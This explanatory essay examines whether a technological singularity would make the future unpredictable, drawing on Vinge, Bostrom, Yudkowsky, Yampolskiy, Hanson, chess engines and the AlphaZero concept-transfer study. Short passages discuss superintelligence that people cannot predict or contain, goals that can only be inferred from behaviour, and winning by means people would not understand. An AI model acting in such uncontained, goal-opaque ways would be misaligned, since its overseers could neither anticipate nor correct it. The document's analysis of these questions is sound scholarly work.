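# The technological singularity as a limit to prediction: the argument, its critics and the comparison with an asteroid impact

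## What does it mean to say that prediction fails after a singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which machines surpass human intelligence and change the world very fast. Many writers who use the phrase also hold that a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field, would make the future impossible to foresee, because the models people use to think about the future would stop working. Critics answer that people can still say a good deal about such a world. One objection is that a physical catastrophe, such as another asteroid impact like Chicxulub, would disrupt human history more. The Chicxulub asteroid was about 10 km wide and hit what is now Mexico 66 million years ago.

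People arguing about whether prediction fails after a singularity can easily mean different things. The claim has stronger and weaker versions, and writers have linked it to other claims, about speed and intelligence, that could be true even if it were false.

### Where the idea came from

This use of the word "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a mathematician who died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about how the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in human life made it look as if the human race was nearing "some essential singularity", after which its affairs could not go on in their familiar form. His account of the conversation is a paraphrase and is only one sentence long.

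In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function does not settle toward any value, or even toward infinity. For example, e^(1/z) grows without bound as z approaches zero through the positive numbers, but shrinks to zero as z approaches zero through the negative numbers. Ulam gives no sign that he meant the term so exactly. But on the next page he describes von Neumann's political forecasting as "a sort of analytic continuation" of his knowledge of history, and analytic continuation, which extends a function beyond the region where it is known, cannot pass through such a point. Still, Ulam's sentence concerns human affairs not continuing rather than prediction failing, and people could foresee an end to life as they know it.

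In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism that he called an intelligence explosion. He imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good thought such a machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. He concluded that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He made forecasts about the explosion himself and did not argue that nobody could see past it. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early.

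Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, made unpredictability central to the idea. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and wrote about it in January 1983 in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the key passage in its entry *Singularity*. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His evidence came partly from his own profession. He believed that the prospect already troubled science-fiction writers, who could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future and needed a nuclear war in the plot to keep the world intelligible a century out. In 2001, Vinge credited von Neumann with the thought that the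 situation would become unknowable, which reads more into Ulam's sentence than it says, and said that they differed over the cause. Vinge's explanation was that technology would create something smarter than humans, and that people cannot know where the creative impetus leads once it no longer comes from them.

*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, is the fullest statement of the argument. Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, from large networks together with their users, from very close links between people and machines, or from biological improvement of the human intellect. He argued for a radical break by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection works, while humans solve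 many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals. Vinge called the event "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". He has also compared humans facing posthumans to goldfish facing humans. A goldfish could not understand people however much information it had about them.

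The sentence about models circulates in two wordings. LessWrong, a discussion site with its own definition of the "event horizon thesis", quotes it without the word "old". A reader of the shorter wording could take Vinge to mean that every model fails, whereas "our old models" leaves room for new ones. Vinge thought something could be said about what follows the singularity. He wrote that he had only analogies to offer for what would happen a month or two after the event, but he went on to discuss human extinction and the niches that human-equivalent machines might fill in a posthuman world. He suggested that the best guesses would come from thinking about "strong superhumanity", meaning minds that are better in kind and not just faster. He also thought that people could still influence the outcome by setting the initial conditions, though he admitted that the right nudge may not be clear.

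### Two images from black holes

Writers on the singularity have borrowed twice from the physics of black holes, and the two images do not mean the same thing.

An event horizon is the surface around a black hole from inside which nothing, including light, can escape. For a non-rotating black hole of mass M, its radius is 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. For the mass of the Sun, this is about 3 km. The known laws of physics still apply at the horizon, so a physicist can use general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to calculate the path of a probe that falls through and what its instruments would record for a while afterwards. The physicist cannot check the answer, because no signal comes back. At the singularity, which lies further in, at the centre, the theory gives infinite density and curvature, and its equations can no longer predict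 what happens next. The Long Now Foundation introduces Vinge's idea by quoting Stephen Hawking's remark that the laws of science and the ability to predict the future would break down. That remark is about the singularity, not the horizon.

Taken strictly, the horizon of a black hole is a poor picture of failed prediction, because it blocks observation but leaves theory intact. The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) writes in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, that people cannot foresee events after a singularity in the way that they cannot peek into a black hole. But forecasters have never been able to observe the future, so if superintelligence created only a barrier to observation, they would be in the position they have always been in.

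Vinge's 1983 comparison was with the centre of the black hole, which suits his purpose better because he expected the models themselves to fail. But in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017), the astrophysicist Piet Hut points out that physicists treat a singularity as a sign that they have pushed a theory too far, not as a description of the world. His example is the early model of the atom in which electrons orbit the nucleus as planets orbit the Sun. A quick calculation showed that such electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, leaving zero distance and infinite attraction. Over a few decades physicists built quantum theory, in which the collapse does not occur. Nobody concluded that atoms really are singularities or that matter is beyond understanding. The comparison therefore supports the claim that present models will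 stop working at some point, but not the claim that no model could work there.

### Pulling the meanings apart

In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, commenting on Vinge, distinguished three things that "the singularity" might refer to: Verticality (very fast technological change), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but it was unclear whether all three belonged to the definition. If very fast change and superintelligence both arrived, but people had foreseen the result quite well, one could say either that a singularity had happened and Vinge was partly mistaken about it, or that no singularity had happened. Bostrom regarded that choice as a question about words. He doubted Unpredictability even if the other two came true, and he thought it unfortunate that people had built it into the definition, because it created a mental block.

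Yudkowsky (2007), who researches the dangers of advanced AI, sorted the discussion into schools of thought, each with a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come | Change follows smooth curves, so one can date new technologies fairly precisely |
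| Event Horizon | Minds better than human ones will make a future far weirder than most science fiction | Only an equally smart mind could know what a superintelligence would do, so the future is "absolutely unpredictable" |
| Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop | The loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

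Yudkowsky credits the Event Horizon thesis to Vinge and treats it as the original meaning of "singularity". He objects to mixing it with other theses about the singularity because, although their core claims support each other, their strong claims contradict one another. For example, anyone who describes 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI assumes that the new minds will neither make the forecast unreliable nor speed up the trend.

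Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of the term in the literature. He called one of them the "prediction horizon", in which rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from current knowledge and experience. Under this definition, prediction can fail because of rapid change alone, without superhuman intelligence.

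Some of the simple models Sandberg reviews show that the features associated with a singularity can occur separately. In one, human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence grows along a straight line, a + bt. Machines overtake people at time t = (X − a)/b. Machine intelligence does not accelerate, and anyone who knew the three constants could calculate the date. Sandberg adds that the overtaking may still come as a surprise if people are bad at noticing differences in intelligence below the human level. In another model, knowledge X grows at the rate r(K − X)X, where K is the maximum possible knowledge and r sets the pace. Growth is slow at first, fastest when X reaches half of K, and then slows again. Some authors have used "singularity" for that midpoint, even though the equation predicts the slowdown that follows.

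Eden concluded that the careful accounts share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He includes unpredictability under discontinuity, along with the different idea of a turning point in history. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose work Eden discusses, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, arguing that on a cosmic scale the step would matter no more than the emergence of earlier complex systems. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, defines a singularity by discontinuity alone, as a fundamental break in human history beyond which people's fate depends largely on how they interact with artificial agents. Such a break would meet his definition even if forecasters had correctly predicted every detail of the world that followed.

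### A strong claim and a weak claim

The claim that prediction fails after a singularity has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that nobody can know anything in advance about the world after a singularity, except perhaps what physics rules out. The weak version is that forecasts become much less detailed and reliable, though some general statements still hold. Yudkowsky's phrase "absolutely unpredictable" expresses the strong version. The futurist group Transpolitica supports the weak version in *What is the Singularity?*, saying that people cannot know which ideas and intentions superintelligent beings will have but can reasonably expect profound changes.

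The strong claim is a universal denial, so it would be refuted by one informative statement about the later world that people have good reason to believe beforehand. A lucky guess would not count, and neither would "nothing will travel faster than light", since the claim exempts physics. LessWrong suggests as a candidate that whoever can predict a superintelligence's goals can predict that it will probably achieve them, by whatever method. Evidence for the strong claim is much harder to find. As Bostrom noted, the claim is not only that people know little about that world but also that they could not know more. Failed forecasts bear on the first point and hardly at all on the second. Someone who accepts the strong claim also cannot consistently say that the world will be strange, dangerous or wonderful, because each of those is a statement about the world after a singularity.

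The weak claim is a comparison, so testing it requires measurement. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a kind of event has a base rate of 30%, meaning it happens in 30% of years, someone who forecasts 30% every year will average 0.21. Forecasters who know something more will do better than 0.21 for next year, a little better for five years out, and no better beyond some distance. That distance is their prediction horizon for that kind of question.

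If the weak claim is right, the horizon for detailed questions (which company, which invention, what price) should shorten sharply once a singularity is under way, while forecasts on some general questions still beat the base rate. It would count against the weak claim if detailed forecasts stayed as accurate as before, or if general forecasts did no better than the base rate. The second result would support the strong claim. But "much less reliable" and "general" are loose terms, so defenders of the weak claim can fit it to almost any result unless they say beforehand which forecasts they expect to stay reliable.

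### Has it already begun?

For most of the claim's history, nobody thought the singularity had arrived. On February 23, 2025, the entrepreneur Elon Musk declared, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces Musk's wording back to Vinge's black hole. On June 10, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In July 2026 both men said that the singularity had arrived. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that it had begun that year.

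Anyone who means Vinge's event, and accepts the strong claim about it, should have nothing to say about what comes next. But Altman made several predictions in his June 2025 essay. He named 2026 as the likely year for systems that can figure out novel insights and 2027 as a possible year for robots that do tasks in the real world. He expected one person to get far more done in 2030 than in 2020. In the 2030s, he wrote, intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant", and people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He was vaguer about later years, and found it hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035. All of this is compatible with the weak claim but not with the strong one.

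Altman's forecast for 2026 appears to have come true. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries one of the Millennium Prizes in mathematics. As many as 10,000 AI agents had worked together to find it. The mathematician Klainerman denies that achievements of this kind show AI inventing new concepts and theories, but Altman had forecast only "novel insights", and the result meets that lower standard. One success is weak evidence of skill at forecasting, especially since Altman knew his own company's plans. Still, he made the forecast from what he called the far side of the horizon, and it proved right fifteen months later.

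Altman writes that the singularity "happens bit by bit", along a smooth curve that always looks vertical to people facing forward and flat to people looking back, so he is describing acceleration without discontinuity. Fortune (2025) took his event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which is closer to Good's idea than to Vinge's. Altman's essay only partly supports that reading, because he calls the use of AI in AI research a "larval version" of self-improvement and says it is not the same as a system that rewrites its own code unaided. Klainerman reads the horizon as a point of no return and doubts that AI has crossed it. He argues that present systems improve particular components under human direction, which is far from a process that sustains itself. None of these readings involves a limit to prediction.

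Clark's usage is close to Altman's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 he put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Unless he thought by October that this had already happened, he was saying that the singularity starts before a model can fully train its successor, and that one can estimate the odds of that step. The same month, in *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) published a short story that tries to imagine what a positive singularity might look like, the kind of exercise Vinge's science-fiction writers had been unable to complete. In another issue of his newsletter, Clark wrote of getting "deeper into the singularity" and passed on a forecast that AI systems' demand for computers will drive up the price of computers.

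In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, which is over in a very short time, from a soft takeoff, which lasts years and whose exact start and end are open to debate. If the present transition is a soft one, Altman and Clark could be right that it has started, even if the part that forecasters could not predict is still ahead. Their forecasts for 2027 and 2028 would then test the weak claim only for the early part of the transition, and would not show what anyone can know about the world at the end of it.

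## Can people predict a mind smarter than their own?

Vinge first met the problem as a writer. He wanted to follow his story "Bookworm, Run!" with one about the first human of artificially raised intelligence. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell sent it back with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author who invents a genius has to supply the genius's ideas. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty*, which reprints Vinge's account, applies the same thought to prediction. The argument runs like this:

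1. Suppose that a person could predict every choice a smarter agent will make.
2. The person could then make those choices too, by doing whatever he or she predicted the agent would do.
3. Anyone who can make all of an agent's choices is at least as smart as the agent.
4. But the agent is smarter than the person.
5. So the person cannot predict every choice the agent will make.

The clearest case is chess, where IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could have predicted Deep Blue's moves could have played just as well by making those moves themselves. Its programmers were much weaker players than Kasparov, so to build a machine that could beat him, they had to give up predicting its exact moves.

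Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. A person can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no superintelligence could do better. The claim also applies only to people who predict without a machine's help, since someone with a copy of Deep Blue could run it on the same position and see its move.

The argument also relies on treating intelligence as a single quantity. Someone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves would be as good as Deep Blue at chess, but that wouldn't show that they were as smart as Deep Blue in general, or smarter. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the usual scale from narrow AI, which does a fixed set of tasks, through general AI to superintelligence. If abilities don't fall on a single scale, the argument has to be made separately for each domain, and a machine might be unpredictable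 in one domain and quite easy to predict in another.

### What Yampolskiy proved

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turns the argument into a short proof by contradiction. He supposes that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false. He concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions such a system will take to reach its objectives, even if they know its ultimate goals.

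The proof shows only that nobody can predict every decision correctly, so everybody gets at least one wrong. Someone could foresee 99 decisions out of 100 without contradicting the proof, which does not establish how many mistakes people will make or whether the mistakes will matter. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still beat chance. He suggests, as a simple heuristic, that an observer's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence, but the proof does not support this extra assumption.

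People also commonly fail to predict every action of minds no smarter than their own. Chess masters cannot foresee an equal opponent's moves exactly, yet nobody treats such games as beyond the limits of prediction. Yampolskiy quotes the point that even a machine less competent than a person can surprise people, because it may search among options that they handle badly. So the unpredictability he proves would not, by itself, make the world after a singularity different from the world before it.

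Yampolskiy relates his result to some older ones in the theory of computation. Rice's theorem states that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. Stephen Wolfram has argued that some programs are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they do is to run them. Both ideas apply even to programs with no intelligence. Irreducible processes can still be predictable in outline, however. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They showed that a coarser description, which leaves out small-scale detail, can sometimes reproduce an automaton's large-scale behaviour even when nobody can predict its individual cells by a shortcut.

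### Surer of the result than of the moves

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to expect it often would. This is an example of Vingean uncertainty, in which an observer cannot predict a smarter agent's particular actions but can still predict that it will tend to reach its goals.

The Elo system, which chess players use to rate their strength, puts numbers on the second half of that. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

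1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. The last column below gives the average Brier score (lower is better) of someone who uses this formula to forecast who wins, supposing for simplicity that there are no draws.

| Rating gap D | Expected score of the stronger player | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
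| 800 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

As the gap in skill between two players widens, the result becomes easier to predict, but the weaker player finds it harder to predict the stronger player's moves, since a player who could predict them all would be just as strong.

Those two facts are compatible, even though the result of a game follows entirely from its moves. LessWrong explains why with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer writes down how likely each legal move is. If there are 20 and the observer has no idea which Deep Blue will choose, each gets 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but the observer should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

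When RandomBlue makes a move that looks bad, the lottery has probably picked a bad move, and the observer can expect to win sooner. When Deep Blue makes such a move, the move is probably good for a reason the observer missed. The observer can hold both sets of beliefs only because nobody has the computing power to follow every line of play to its end. The forecast of the result therefore comes from knowing Deep Blue's goal and how good it is at reaching it, not from adding up forecasts of the moves. So a failure to predict a superintelligence's actions does not establish the strong claim.

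Chess also gives some idea of how many moves the weaker side will fail to predict. *Limits of the Technological Singularity (2020)* reports an experiment with the chess program Stockfish on 100 positions, each reached after the program had played itself for 20 moves. The experimenters repeatedly doubled the number of positions Stockfish examined before choosing a move. Once it was examining about 2^19 positions (half a million), another doubling changed its choice only about 5% of the time. A player who could reproduce the shallower search would have predicted about 95% of the deeper search's moves. But the paper also estimates that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time (two moves in a 40-move game), and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of games.

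So an observer might foresee nearly everything a slightly stronger player does and still miss the moves that decide the game. The paper concludes more broadly that machines with vastly more computing power would be only modestly better than people at planning. That is a lot to infer from one program searching deeper in one game. The paper notes that AlphaZero, which works quite differently, decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match.

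*Limits of the Technological Singularity* also warns against using Elo ratings to compare very unequal players. The ratings are based on winning percentages, and once one player wins every game, the percentage cannot show how much better that player is. Elo ratings therefore support the claim that a far stronger player will nearly always win, but they cannot measure how far a superintelligence is ahead of people. They were also made for a game with fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning.

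### When the goal is unknown

The forecast that Deep Blue will win depends on knowing that it is programmed to win. Suppose an observer watches a chess program rated 800 points above its opponent, but has heard that someone may have programmed it to lose. Let q be the probability that it is programmed to win, and assume that a program this strong can nearly always lose if programmed to. Its expected score is then about 0.99 × q. If q is 0.5, the expected score is about 0.5, the same as for two equal players. The observer can be confident that the game will be lopsided, but has no idea which side will win. Making the program even stronger does not help, because the expected score can never rise above q.

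Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written the rule it used to compare positions. No one writes such a rule for a system that learns from examples and rewards, so its developers have to infer its goals from its behaviour.

People who know a superintelligence's goal may also be unable to predict most of what they care about. Someone can predict that Deep Blue will win without predicting how long the game will last or which pieces will be left on the board. Those details hardly matter to chess players, but Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. For example, a forecast that a superintelligence will end a disease could come true with very different outcomes for the patients. If the goal is something like "make the world better", people could know the wording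 and still not know which world would satisfy it.

The agent must also be able to reach the goal. However intelligent it is, it can't reliably win at a fair roulette wheel. Vinge once suggested that after a singularity, people might be able to attain any goal they could state, provided that success could be measured objectively. In his 1998 replies to a group of commentators, he accepted that the physicist Michael Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that nobody could attain, such as sending signals faster than light.

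An observer can infer something about a mind even when its goals are completely unfamiliar. In a thought experiment on LessWrong, people find a giant alien machine. They might recognise metal pipes as a stable way of keeping a shape and superconducting cables as an efficient way of carrying power. They could then conclude that something very intelligent had built the machine for some purpose, without ever learning the purpose. The reasoning works because many different goals require the same intermediate aims, such as obtaining energy.

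### Goldfish, insects and universal computers

All of this assumes that people could understand the goal if someone told them what it was. Vinge's comparison with a goldfish implies that they could not. A goldfish cannot predict its owner's next action, and because it has no concept of a mortgage or a wedding, it also cannot predict that the owner will succeed in paying for one. If people stood in the same relation to posthumans, they could predict even less than Vingean uncertainty allows.

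The economist Robin Hanson objected in 1998 that the goldfish comparison treats intelligence as a ranking in which no creature can understand one placed much higher. He thought that understanding another mind depends mainly on being able to think abstractly at all and on knowing enough about minds. Theories of language, logic and computation draw a sharp line between systems that can express a very wide range of claims and systems that can express only a few. People, unlike goldfish, are already on the more expressive side of that line, so the gap between people and posthumans would not be like the gap between goldfish and people. Hanson also noted that groups already manage things too complex for any of their members to understand. He thought our view of the future would fade into a fog of possibilities, as it always has, rather than end at Vinge's opaque wall.

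Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. He defended a milder claim, close to the weak claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively less understandable than past advances. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he said that over the previous five or ten years he had found a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. He now imagined a superhuman whose conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, but which had extraordinarily good intuition because it did an enormous amount of unconscious work. People could imagine such a creature fairly easily, because it would be an extension of what they already are.

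The computer programmer Hal Finney answered a version of the comparison that uses insects, in an email list discussion that included replies from Vinge (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He conceded that insects understand nothing about people, but argued that their instincts contain a rough model of the world that works fairly well on people. Butterflies flee from large animals, including humans trying to catch them, and lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have done very well by living close to people. Finney concluded that humans might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding them.

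Natural selection shaped his insects' instincts over millions of generations, whereas humanity would be meeting superintelligence for the first time. Insects also do badly when people use a method unlike anything in the insects' history, such as insecticide. The example shows that prediction does not require understanding, which counts against the strong claim, but it gives less reason to think that people could predict the dangers.

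Some of this gap would come from knowledge rather than intelligence. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, although both had the same kind of brain. Karl Popper similarly argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. The writers Yampolskiy quotes use the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for an agent that can win by means that people did not imagine and would not understand even if they glimpsed them. These writers think this is more likely in domains that are rich and only partly understood, such as human psychology. They would not expect even a superintelligence to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents, because people know the rules of chemistry very precisely.

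Another reply to the goldfish analogy comes from the theory of computation. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the steps of any program, and so is universal in this sense. If a superintelligence is a program, a patient person could in principle reproduce everything it does. A reader commenting on Arbital makes this point about Deep Blue, and asks whether it is better than people at chess or only faster.

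The same reader concedes that the calculation would take too long to be feasible. In the Stockfish experiment, the deepest search evaluated 2^34 positions, about 17 billion, in roughly four hours. A person evaluating one position per second without sleeping would need 544 years, so the prediction would come centuries after the move. The universality argument therefore refutes Yampolskiy's conclusion only for people with unlimited time, which nobody has.

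Memory is another problem. Paper can store any amount of information, but a person can keep only a little of it in mind at once. Someone could carry out all 17 billion steps correctly and arrive at a queen sacrifice without any idea why it was good. Universality guarantees that people can follow a computation, but not that they will understand it. To understand the machine's choices, they would need an explanation short enough to learn.

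### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Whether such explanations exist is partly an empirical question, and chess is one place to test it. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that it had still learned many human chess concepts, which they could recover from the activity of its neural network.

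Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not already have. For any position, the network produces a long list of numbers, z. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it rated lower, and searched for a list of weights v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

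at every step, where z⁺ comes from the better line and z⁻ from the worse one. They chose the weights whose absolute values had the smallest sum, which keeps most of them at or near zero. Each v stands for one candidate concept, something that is more present when AlphaZero plays well.

They then filtered the candidates for teachability and novelty. A concept counted as teachable if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved on new positions after training on examples of it. To count as novel, it had to be easier to reconstruct from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2%.

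Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the human trial. In phase 1, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, but nobody named or explained the concepts. In phase 3, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

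| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn and weakening the king. It then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better game, although this trade breaks one of the first rules people learn. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

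A correct answer was one that matched AlphaZero's, so the scores also measure how well some of the world's best players anticipated a stronger one. They matched its answers on a quarter of the puzzles at first, and on nearly half after a short lesson in which they studied examples of its play. The researchers had drawn the concepts from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so the players would presumably match it more often in ordinary positions.

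The evidence is thin, though. Schut and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept. No comparison group of grandmasters took the second test without the lesson, so easier puzzles or practice could explain some of the gain. The lesson may also have taught the players to look for odd-looking moves in general. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The reported average gain is 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. If each concept is treated as one observation, the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin.

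The filtering matters more for the dispute about goldfish. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, described AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The trial supports that claim for some of the concepts that had already passed a test of teachability. Many of the rejected candidates may have been familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but the study cannot show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. It does refute the idea that people cannot understand anything a superhuman player has discovered. Chess is a favourable case, however, because humans and AlphaZero play by the same rules and have the same goal.

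### Proofs that people can check

People can sometimes check mathematical proofs that they had failed to find. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came with a computer-checked proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. This conjecture, about the difficulty of computing certain formulas, had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs also came in versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Checking a proof this way doesn't require understanding how anyone came up with it.

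The two results also differ in what people could have predicted. Most specialists already believed that VP ≠ VNP, so someone who expected AI systems to settle the question could have predicted the answer with some confidence, though not the argument. The Navier–Stokes problem asked whether solutions to the equations of fluid flow always stay smooth or can break down. Vingean uncertainty was clearest here, because knowing that thousands of capable agents were working on the problem gave people reason to expect a solution but didn't help them predict which answer the agents would find.

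People can check a proof only after it exists, so checking does not improve their ability to forecast. It still counts against the goldfish comparison, because a goldfish cannot verify its owner's work. But a correct proof can be thousands of steps long and leave its readers with little sense of why the theorem is true. Mathematics is also unusual in having an agreed standard that a machine can apply line by line. Nobody has a similar checker for a plan to reorganise an economy or keep the peace between two countries, so people would have to judge it in advance using what they know about how societies work.

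## Would knowledge of history and society stop applying?

People have learned how societies work by watching human beings. A life insurer can price a policy because people age at much the same rate everywhere. A government can deter theft with prison because a thief has one body and a limited number of years to lose. Every market, army and constitution that historians have studied depended on people who needed food and sleep, could be in only one place at a time and died within about a century. If machines without these features made most of the decisions, what people learned from human cases might no longer apply, even if the machines were no cleverer than people.

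### Yudkowsky's blank slate

Yudkowsky gave the most sweeping version of this argument in a 1998 essay, written in his teens. He wrote that people who ask how the singularity will change the world carry their ordinary assumptions into it without noticing. Those assumptions began as observations of what is normal, and he traced the causes of what is normal back to evolution, the physics of everyday objects, or game theory among mortals (game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose). He concluded that "none of these principles survive."

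He thought that superintelligent designers would overrule whatever evolution had built into living things and would find everyday matter wasteful. His example was a basketball in flight, which traces one simple curve using septillions of tiny parts that could be computing something. He expected a superintelligence to turn the ball into a computer and simulate the game. As for game theory, he asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or even more than one agent. He advised anyone arguing about life after the singularity to check that they could program the argument into an AI that starts with no assumptions.

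That is a good test because it exposes hidden premises. The claim that thieves fear prison, for example, assumes that a thief cannot leave a copy of himself outside. Some arguments pass the test, such as those of game theory, which are conditional. If two parties want the same thing and cannot both have it, certain consequences follow. Yudkowsky's questions are about whether such conditions will hold. If they do not, the theorem does not apply, but it is still true.

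The essay also contains confident statements about the world after the singularity, for example that the superintelligent beings living in it would be better than people at working out what is good and more likely to act on it. Yudkowsky later told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person.

The Australian writer Damien Broderick was more tentative the same year. He suspected that none of the lessons of history would apply after the mid-twenty-first century, with possible exceptions for the laws of physics and for game theory, which Yudkowsky had ruled out.

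Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, argues that trends become less reliable the further people project them, because nobody can guess what an engineer will invent in ten years, let alone forty. He contrasts this with a 1996 US Air Force study in which more than 200 participants produced 3,300 pages about the world of 2025. They described six possible futures, including one dominated by multinational corporations and another in which 15% of the world is rich and the rest has nothing to lose. Broderick complained that none of the six included a truly discontinuous technology. The planners varied who would hold power but always assumed it would be humans. That assumption did little harm to their forecasts, since people were still running every government and army in 2025, even though Musk and Altman both announced the event horizon that year.

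### Minds that can be copied

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate so fast that "pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on. Social knowledge would be especially hard to apply to such minds, because it describes people, who exchange thoughts slowly through speech and writing and each remain one person for life. Vinge also thought the ordinary frame of good and evil would not fit such a world, because it assumes "isolated, immutable minds" with only weak links between them.

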